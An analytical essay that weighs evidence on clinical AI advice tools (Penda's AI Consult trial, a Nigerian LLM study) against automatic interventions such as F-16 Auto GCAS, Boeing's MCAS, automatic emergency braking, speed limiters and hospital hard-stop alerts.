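Better notes matter only if they help patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. They ran a trial at Penda's 16 clinics, randomly assigning 52 of 103 clinical officers to AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no part in the trial.

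Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which patients had received AI-supported care. Kenyan family doctors, who didn't know this either, then decided which cases were treatment failures. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while NPR reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both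 add that the difference was not statistically significant.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the mix of clinics probably does. They randomized officers and not patients, and the two groups ended up in different places. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI and 9% of those without, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where AI patients were concentrated, the raw count will make the AI look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

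| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined result is worse with AI because most of the patients treated with it went to the clinic where failures are common. Differences between officers can distort the raw count in the same way if a few officers who saw many patients also had many failures. The adjusted result is therefore the better estimate, though it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures.

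### What the interval allows

The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be 2,000 fewer failures, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. AI Consult probably does not halve treatment failures, which is the effect the trial was designed to detect. The results are consistent with a benefit well worth four cents a patient, no benefit, or slight harm. Alerts in general may cause harm, since deaths rose at some hospitals in a trial of kidney-injury alerts.

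A small effect is about what we would expect from the earlier study, because many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Without AI, that study's reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits, while treatment failed in only 2% of visits in the trial. Even if every failure came from such an error, only one error in 28 would lead to a failure. At that rate, preventing 72 errors per 1,000 visits would prevent two or three failures. One of the trial's authors told NPR that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

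The trial may also have understated the effect. All of Penda's clinicians could use version 1 in 2024, and some officers in the comparison group may have used version 2 until four days before the trial began. Anything they learned from the tool would narrow the gap between the groups.

The trial's other results were mixed. When doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for diagnoses, treatment plans and notes were about 70% higher for officers with AI. But the officers' handling of particular conditions hardly changed. Among feverish patients whose antibiotic treatment the researchers checked, treatment was correct for 42% of those seen with AI and 46% of those seen without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition were also similar with and without AI.

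One reason for the split could be that reviewers were partly rating the software's own writing. The medical record let officers copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, and a reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell whether the officer examined the patient more carefully or just wrote more.

### Checking the advice against the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently, and later graded both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. Neither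 the health workers' plans nor the model's advice affected anyone's treatment.

Health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of their plans and said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point. The advice reduced missing medications and missing care instructions by about two points each, but it also led to more tests that the doctors considered useless.

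The laboratory results were no more encouraging. In this table, a test is needless if a health worker ordered it for someone who turned out not to have the condition or had no symptoms of it.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Tested before advice | Tested after advice | Needless tests before | Needless tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 300 | 278 |
| Urinary infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 38 |
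| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 60 |

In the one malaria case that went wrong after the advice, the health worker misunderstood it. The model's advice was to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

Abaluck and colleagues also gave the plans for 59 of the patients to senior academic doctors, who read the notes without seeing the patients. These doctors strongly preferred the revised plans and found errors in them 16 percentage points less often. The doctors who had examined the same 59 patients saw no significant difference. The two groups disagreed mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the academic doctors thought would gain much more from the extra treatment. The academic doctors may have been right, since they had more training, but the disagreement is a reason to discount the favourable reviews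 of notes in both Kenyan studies.

The Nigerian study is weaker evidence about graded alerts because its model gave nearly four recommendations per patient in a single block of text, regardless of urgency, and the health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers. A system that alerted them only to the most dangerous problems might have done better.

### Should red alerts be harder to refuse?

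In the Kenyan trial, doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the advice, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

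This seems to be a strong case for firmer intervention, because clinicians receive good advice, have to acknowledge it, and then usually fail to act on it properly. People may also be poor at telling good advice from bad. In the Nigerian study, health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plans closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that would have moved them further away. If clinicians' discretion filters out so little bad advice, limiting that discretion does less harm than it seems to.

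Two patients died during the quality study in cases where the clinician did not see, or may not have seen, AI Consult's red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the silent group, where the alerts were hidden. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom AI Consult recommended oxygen. That clinician had the tool, but red alerts weren't yet appearing reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A hard stop might have helped in the second case, but so might an alert that always appeared.

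The 71.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Clinicians ignored the advice in only 232 of the 1,000 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from people who had followed at least part of it. They may have left out anything from a vital drug to a line in the notes. The reviewers also judged from written records, while a clinician may know that a patient can't afford a drug or has already refused it.

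The 91.8% rating doesn't show that the alerts were needed, either. Advice to record another detail can be safe and appropriate and still make no difference to the patient. Njeri finds about half of AI Consult's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong, which fits both the high rating and the low rate of full compliance. In the Nigerian study, which compared recommendations with the plan of a doctor who had examined the patient, 35% pointed away from that plan. Those recommendations weren't all dangerous, but they would be poor ones to enforce.

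Suppose Penda made every red alert a hard stop that clinicians could clear only by following its advice. If clinicians currently neglect good and bad advice equally, the change would be worthwhile only if the average harm from following unsafe advice were less than about 22 times the average benefit from following good advice. The trial suggests that the average benefit is small, so a few serious mistakes could outweigh it. If 40% of Penda's 400,000 annual visits produced one red alert each and 4.2% of those alerts gave unsafe advice, the hard stop would push clinicians towards unsafe advice more than 6,000 times a year.

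A better model would improve these odds. Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, and the rate for a current model is probably below 4.2%. The low compliance rate may not improve as much, because it depends on people as well as on the advice. Without changing the model or blocking anyone, Penda's coaching campaign halved the share of visits that ended in red, so coaching is an obvious thing to try before a hard stop.

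If Penda wanted a hard stop, it could start with advice that does no harm when it is wrong. Measuring an infant's oxygen again takes little time and hurts nobody, so even a small chance of danger justifies insisting on it. A hard stop on prescriptions is riskier. One clinician complained that AI Consult kept giving red alerts for injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything. With a hard stop, that clinician would have had to prescribe tablets the patient couldn't keep down, or find someone who could lift the block.

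## Systems that take control in an emergency

A clinician at Penda can take a minute to think about a red alert, but a pilot or driver may have only a second or two, or may be unconscious, so even a perfect warning may not help. Engineers have built systems for these cases that fly the aircraft or brake the car automatically.

### When a takeover can beat a warning

In the prescribing example, changing the doctor's order was worthwhile only above a 33% chance of error, because a needless change did so much harm. A takeover looks much better under four conditions:

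1. The person has too little time to respond, or can't respond at all.
2. The danger is narrow and the system can measure it well. Whether an aircraft is about to hit a hill is that kind of question, and whether an antibiotic suits a patient usually isn't.
3. The system knows a manoeuvre that is safe in nearly every situation where it would act.
4. The person can get control back quickly, which limits the harm of a needless takeover.

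### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted, or unconscious after hard turns have drained the blood from their heads. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Ground-proximity warnings have saved many lives, but they can't help an unconscious pilot. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, which pulls the aircraft up by itself.

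FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a system with two main parts, a monitor and a controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a collision is highly likely, the controller takes over and steers the aircraft away from the ground. On the F-16, according to the aviation site Fighter Sweep, the controller rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

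The timing depends on how much height the escape uses. For an aircraft diving at angle $\gamma$ and constant speed $v$, a pull of $n$ g loses

$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right)$$

before the aircraft is level, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 652 knots in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull loses about 2,700 feet, and the aircraft falls another 780 feet during every second before the pull begins. From 6,000 feet above flat ground, it would crash in 7.7 seconds, and the pull would have to start within 4.3. A real system must start a little earlier, to allow for rolling level and for errors in the map.

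Auto GCAS waits until it is almost too late to avoid the ground. A pilot in a steep dive who needs two seconds to understand a warning and react would lose almost 1,600 feet, so a warning would have to sound that much higher to be as effective. At that height, many steep dives are deliberate and the pilot doesn't need a warning.

The speed in this example comes from a real case described in Fighter Sweep. A student pilot had passed out, and an instructor was calling for a pull-up when Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Loss of control to full recovery took just under 30 seconds, and pilots can stay incapacitated for far longer than that.

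Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also override it during the manoeuvre, according to Defence Blog. Disoriented pilots who realise they are in trouble can start a recovery themselves with a switch.

Slower, less powerful aircraft can't always climb over terrain ahead, so they need more than one escape path. In *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, Trombetta (2016) tested software that continuously calculates three or five escape paths for heavy aircraft. It does nothing while any path is clear. When all of them would hit terrain, it flies the one that would take longest to do so, with a safety margin in time. Trombetta tested it in a Learjet flying over simulated terrain and concluded that three paths were enough, provided all three included a climb. Extra paths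 should also reduce needless interventions, because the system can wait until no path is clear.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The engineers gave Auto GCAS three priorities, in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid the ground.

The order seems backwards for a system whose only purpose is to prevent crashes into the ground. It also seems to conflict with the threshold formula. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up, the formula justifies pulling up at a 0.1% chance of a crash, but Auto GCAS waits until a crash is almost certain.

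Allowing the system to wait removes the conflict. While there is still time to recover, pulling up now does no more good than pulling up a second later, and the pilot may pull up in that second. Waiting also gives the system better evidence about the pilot. A pilot who was awake and aware of the ground would normally pull up before the last moment, so failing to do so is a strong sign of trouble.

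The first priority applies when the system's information may be wrong. The pull-up that saves an upright aircraft would drive an inverted one into the ground, so Auto GCAS switches itself off if it can't verify the readings from its orientation sensors. The pilot is then no worse off than in an aircraft without the system.

The second priority helps ensure that pilots keep the system on. The FAA VAIL Project explains that pilots turn off automation that keeps interfering, and it can't save anyone once it is off. Needless pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot, which is one of the causes of the crashes the system is meant to prevent.

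### The record in fighters and in civil aircraft

The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. According to the FAA VAIL Project's page, F-16s with the system had gone more than eight years without the kind of crash it is designed to prevent.

No trial compared similar pilots with and without Auto GCAS, and a few of the 11 might have recovered on their own. Still, the evidence is unusually direct, because each save left a record of an aircraft diving at the ground and then pulling up with nobody flying it. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units. If those tests were typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate is probably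 below 0.2%. That figure doesn't cover needless recoveries in ordinary flying.

NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* credits warnings with virtually eliminating crashes into the ground among large commercial carriers, though such crashes still kill roughly 100 people a year in the United States. Airliners have two pilots and don't dive at 652 knots, so someone can usually respond in time. NASA adapted the fighter technology for light aircraft as a warning app for a tablet or phone, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since tested for needless activations in light aircraft.

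### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known automatic system of this kind to fail is MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Bigger engines made the MAX handle differently from earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls.

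Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, one angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, was reading about 21 degrees too high. As a result, MCAS, the aircraft's automatic trim system, pushed the nose down when the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. The pilots trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times.

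Boeing had connected MCAS to only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so it did not meet the second condition, that the system must measure the danger well. Comparing the sensors would have exposed the fault. Auto GCAS would have shut down if it couldn't verify such an important reading, but MCAS acted on the faulty one.

MCAS's repeated activations violated the third condition, that the manoeuvre be known to be safe. One small movement of the tail may be harmless, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming against it, and repeated movements could put the plane into a dive. The repeated activations also violated the fourth condition, because pilots who regained control kept it for only a few seconds.

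The Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and pilot training. That also broke the fourth condition, because an override is of little use to pilots who don't know the system exists. Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electric power to the tail's trim motor, and a different crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. The crew of Flight 610 had the same switches but no information about the system they were fighting.

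MCAS hardly met the first condition either. It was designed to make the aircraft handle predictably at high angles of attack, and pilots already had a separate stall warning. Boeing relied on pilots to notice a false activation and correct it quickly. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption had left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots of Flight 610 had to diagnose the problem with several of those alarms going off at once.

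After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines instructions for dealing with a false MCAS activation, but these didn't prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had the same kind of sensor failure. Its crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They switched it back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. In its 2022 final report, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau named the repeated false commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that they were a cause, but argued that the crew's handling of trim and engine power was another.

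Boeing's redesign fixed each of these faults. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column.

### What automatic braking adds to a warning

Automatic emergency braking meets the four conditions fairly well at city speeds. Suppose a car doing 80 km/h approaches a stopped one on a dry road. Braking at 0.9 g, it needs 28 metres to stop, so it stops just in time if the system brakes at that distance. If the system only sounds a warning at that point and the driver takes one second to brake, the car hits the stopped one at about 71 km/h.

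Crash records suggest that adding automatic braking to a collision warning prevents more crashes than the warning alone. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, pools data on vehicle equipment and crashes. Taipei Times (2022) reported its comparison of cars in 12 million police-reported crashes. Cars with only a collision warning had 16% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with neither system, while cars with both had 49% fewer. The gap is large, although the cars and their drivers may have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned the equipment at random.

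A later PARTS study, summarised by MITRE (2025), also found a 49% reduction. The reduction rose from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* reports a reduction of up to 60% in rear-end crashes with injuries.

Automatic braking for pedestrians was much less effective, reducing single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9%. A plausible reason is that people are harder to detect than cars, especially at night, which makes the danger harder to measure. They can also step into the road within the car's stopping distance, when braking may be too late to prevent a crash.

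Above roughly 50 km/h, a system that avoids a crash by braking alone has to act while an alert driver could still steer around the obstacle. More of its interventions will be needless at these speeds, because some drivers were about to steer away. To avoid a collision by braking at 0.9 g, a car must start 1.3 seconds before it would hit the obstacle at 80 km/h and 1.6 seconds before at 100 km/h. Swerving two metres sideways takes about 0.8 seconds at either speed if the tyres grip well.

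### The US braking rule and its test for false activation

The US rule for light vehicles, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires both a warning and automatic braking for vehicles ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph), and for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h (45 mph). On the test track, the car must avoid touching a stopped vehicle from up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. It must also avoid pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness.

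The rule requires two tests for needless braking, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g to any braking the driver applies. Braking at 0.25 g slows a car by about 9 km/h every second, so the rule still allows some needless braking that a driver would notice.

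These tests will catch a crude system that brakes for any large piece of metal, but they are a poor measure of how often a car will brake needlessly in ordinary use. The track has no overhead signs or bridges, and testing stops in rain or fog. A fault that appears once in 10,000 kilometres would almost certainly escape both tests and still annoy the average driver every year.

The rule also bars manufacturers from providing an off switch, except in police vehicles, though automatic braking may switch off in special modes such as towing. The system must normally return to its default setting whenever the car starts. The ban stops drivers from disabling a useful system, but they also can't turn it off if it works badly, so the limited testing for false activation is more of a concern.

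The US rule requiring automatic emergency braking was not yet in force at the start of December 2026, and its text sets a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has proposed moving that deadline to September 2031. The change is not final, although the agency's press release of 24 November 2026 is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency's early tests found that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It has also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

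Carmakers wanted more than a delay to the rule, and their trade association challenged it in court in January 2025, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) describe in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The case was still on hold in April 2026. The association's president had said that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA had estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, and that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed delay unnecessary and dangerous.

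Nearly all new American cars have some form of automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work. Under a voluntary pledge from 2016, a car could qualify by slowing by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. Many current systems do far better than that. But to avoid a crash entirely at 80 km/h, a car must start braking while the driver still has other choices, and I think the agency is right to ask for evidence on false braking before it enforces that requirement.

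### Advice and control compared in speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance finds the current speed limit from a map, a camera or both. Some versions only warn the driver. Others make the accelerator pedal vibrate or push back, and others stop the car from accelerating past the limit, with or without an override. Because they all use the same information for the same purpose, they allow an unusually clean comparison of advice with control.

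Carsten (2016), in *The Science Behind Intelligent Speed Assistance*, gives estimates for Great Britain:

| Form | Can the driver exceed the limit? | Estimated cut in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes, by ignoring it | 2.7% |
| Limiter with override | Yes, by a deliberate action | 12.0% |
| Limiter without override | No | 28.9% |

On these figures, a warning provides about a tenth of the benefit of a strict limiter, and a limiter with an override provides about two-fifths. Carsten's estimates come from changes in speed and earlier research on how speed affects risk, not from crash counts. In one model of that relationship, injury crashes vary with the square of speed and fatal crashes with its fourth power, so driving 5% slower would cut injury crashes by about 10% and fatal crashes by about 19%. These models can't account for new dangers that a limiter might create, such as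 a car being unable to speed up to finish overtaking.

The evidence on drivers' behaviour is better for the limiter with an override. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Executive Summary of Project Results*, lent converted cars to 79 British drivers for six months each. The limiter was off for the first and last months and on for the four in between. When it was on, it kept the car from accelerating past the speed limit, and the pedal vibrated if the driver pressed too hard. Drivers could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or flooring the pedal.

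With the limiter on, drivers covered less distance above the speed limit on every type of road except 20 mph roads. The highest speeds fell most. When the researchers switched it off, speeding mostly returned, so the limiter had restrained drivers without changing their habits much. Younger drivers, men and people who had said they intended to speed used the override more than others, so the limiter did least to restrain some of the people it could have helped most. Drivers overrode it most on 70 mph roads. They also felt at greater risk with it when overtaking or in fast traffic, which is a reason to keep the override.

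Speeding is rarely an emergency like those Auto GCAS handles. Drivers have plenty of time to respond to a warning and often choose not to. A limiter works better than a warning because it slows drivers who don't want to slow down, so it has to be justified by the harm that speeding does to others. That is a weaker basis for taking away the final say, since a driver may have a good reason to go faster for a moment. A limiter with an override therefore suits this case better than a strict one. After the British trial, 56% of the drivers approved of compulsory use by everyone, and 54% would have had a voluntary version in their own car.

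Current systems also sometimes show the wrong speed limit. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. The worst car showed the right limit over 91.3% of the distance it drove, but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best scored 98.4% and 90.3%. European approval tests measure accuracy by distance, which hides errors where the limit changes and drivers most need the information. The cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph. A false 5 mph reading is a nuisance if the system only warns the driver, but it could be deadly on a fast road if a limiter with no override acts on it.

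### Switching the systems off

The European Union has required speed assistance on new cars since July 2024, but warnings alone satisfy the requirement. While the rules were in draft, the European Transport Safety Council opposed accepting sound warnings. It argued that research had repeatedly found advisory versions ineffective, and cited a study in which drivers rated sounds the most annoying type of feedback. If the council is right, the law allows the version that does least for safety and gives drivers the most reason to turn it off.

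Drivers do turn these systems off. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 German truck drivers, 59% of whom did not use their assistance systems continuously. Lane-keeping was the least popular system, with 56% turning it off, followed by speed assistance. Most car drivers who told the British consumer group Which? that they had disabled speed assistance said they didn't feel they needed it. Speeding drivers who feel in control are likely to say the same, so that answer doesn't show that the system was wrong.

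Some drivers turn off even automatic braking, which has a much stronger record. CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows* puts the share who said they had done so at 34% in the UK and 16% in Australia, though some may have turned it off only once. European rules require both braking and speed assistance to turn back on whenever the car starts, as Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* explains, so drivers who dislike them have to switch them off on every journey.

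A limiter can prevent more injury crashes than a warning even if many drivers disable it. Carsten's estimate of 12.0% for a limiter with an override already allows for drivers who override it, but not for those who disable it. If the people who disabled it were typical drivers, the limiter would need to stay on for only about a quarter of all driving to prevent more injury crashes than a warning that everyone left on. In practice the share would have to be higher, because the people who switch it off are probably the ones who speed.

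## Harm from intervening too much, and ways to reduce it

Unlike drivers, hospital staff usually cannot switch off warnings that annoy them. A system that intervenes too much can harm patients. Clinicians may respond to a correct alert with useless or harmful care, and a block may delay needed treatment. Staff who see too many alerts may stop reading them, and people who rely on a system may lose some of their judgement or skill. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

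### An accurate alert that did not help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It often causes no symptoms and doctors often miss it, so many hospitals have software that warns doctors when a blood test shows it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested one of these alerts on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, a pop-up appeared when a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. It offered a set of tests to order but no advice about that patient's treatment. For the other half, the software recorded when the pop-up would have appeared but didn't show it.

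The alert was almost always right. Laboratory errors caused it to misidentify only 11 patients as having a kidney injury, giving a positive predictive value of 99.8%. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids for more of the patients with alerts than those without (38.4% compared with 34.8%) and recorded the diagnosis more often (70% compared with 63%). But patients with alerts did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them had died, started dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those without alerts.

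In the threshold formula, $B$ depends on what people can do once they know about a problem. Doctors have no proven way to limit most acute kidney injuries, so alerting them to one may bring very little benefit, even if the software detects it reliably.

### More deaths at two of the six hospitals

At the two non-teaching hospitals, far more patients died within 14 days when clinicians saw the alert, a difference that was not visible in the average across all hospitals.

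| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation. A gap this large at the non-teaching hospitals would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 but didn't eliminate the increase. The death rate among patients without alerts wasn't unusually low either. It was 8.6%, the same as the death rate after kidney injury at those hospitals two years before the trial.

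Chance seems a more plausible explanation given how Wilson and colleagues found the gap. They had planned to compare the hospitals, and wrote that into the protocol before alerts began at the two where deaths rose, but they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, so it isn't very surprising that one division looks striking. A test of whether the alert's effect on deaths varied among the six hospitals, which needs no grouping, gave a borderline P value of 0.05.

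The totals also make the harm harder to believe. The non-teaching hospitals had about 27 more deaths than expected from the death rates among patients without alerts, and the teaching hospitals had about 28 fewer. Anyone who concludes that the alert caused deaths at the non-teaching hospitals should take almost as seriously the possibility that it prevented deaths at the teaching hospitals, which few readers of the trial have been inclined to believe.

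Nobody has found how the alert could have caused the deaths. Wilson and colleagues checked whether extra fluids, harmful drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who got the alert or the number of other alerts could account for them, and none did. They suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care or pushed them to do something for the sake of it. Larger hospitals may also have better safeguards against mistakes such as wrong doses. Hospital records would show little of this, so the failure to find a mechanism weakens the case that the alert caused harm but doesn't refute it.

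The trial is good evidence that the alert didn't help overall and weak evidence that it caused deaths at some hospitals. Since the alert has no demonstrated benefit, even the possibility that it caused deaths is a strong reason not to use it. The ethics boards had allowed the trial without patients' consent because a pop-up seemed so unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

### Alerts that name the drugs to stop

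A natural improvement is to tell the doctor what to do. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients at four hospitals who had a kidney injury and were taking a drug that might make it worse. The drugs were anti-inflammatory painkillers, a group of blood-pressure drugs, and acid reducers called proton pump inhibitors.

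Doctors stopped at least one of these drugs within a day for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without. Among patients with alerts, 23.1% died, received dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury, compared with 25.3% of those without. The relative risk was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.01), so the alerts may have had a useful benefit or none. Slightly fewer patients died with alerts (10.0% compared with 11.2%), though that difference could also be due to chance.

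The details don't fit the simple explanation that the alert works by getting doctors to stop harmful drugs. Guidelines most strongly recommend stopping the painkillers, but doctors already did so for 79% of patients without an alert, and the alert raised this only to 82%. Patients on acid reducers seemed to benefit most, yet stopping the acid reducer accounted for only about a tenth of their estimated benefit. The alert's effect again varied among hospitals (P = 0.03).

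*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Chinese trial of 2,208 adults in which the alert came with a standard set of treatment steps. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injuries, but patients' kidneys recovered no better. This alert and both of the American ones were successes when measured by whether they changed what doctors did.

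Most prescribing alerts have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing and that most of those that measured patient outcomes reported improvements. In one exception, surgical wound infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert intended to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

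### A near hard stop that delayed treatment

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing a "nearly hard stop" for this combination, randomly assigning 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. According to Penn Medicine, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other clinicians kept the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened.

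The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it considered the block so obviously better that leaving some patients without it would be unethical.

With the block, clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the other group. But the board ended the trial after six months because four patients hadn't promptly received a drug they needed. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people".

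This trial's measure of success couldn't have revealed the problem. Strom and colleagues counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't re-enter the order within 10 minutes, whether the clinician had switched to a safer antibiotic or given up on a drug the patient urgently needed.

Clinicians dropped 111 of the 194 blocked orders. At the other group's rate, they would have dropped about 26, or 85 fewer, so there was about one delay for every 21 extra orders dropped. If fewer than one in 21 of those combinations would have led to a serious bleed, the block caused more delays than it prevented bleeds. The true benefit was probably smaller than this rough calculation suggests, because a pharmacist could have dealt with some of the other group's orders after the 10 minutes were up.

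The designers had chosen a favourable case for a hard stop. Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter, and most other candidates rest on weaker evidence. Even so, about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A rule based only on drug names can't identify the patients who have good reason to take both.

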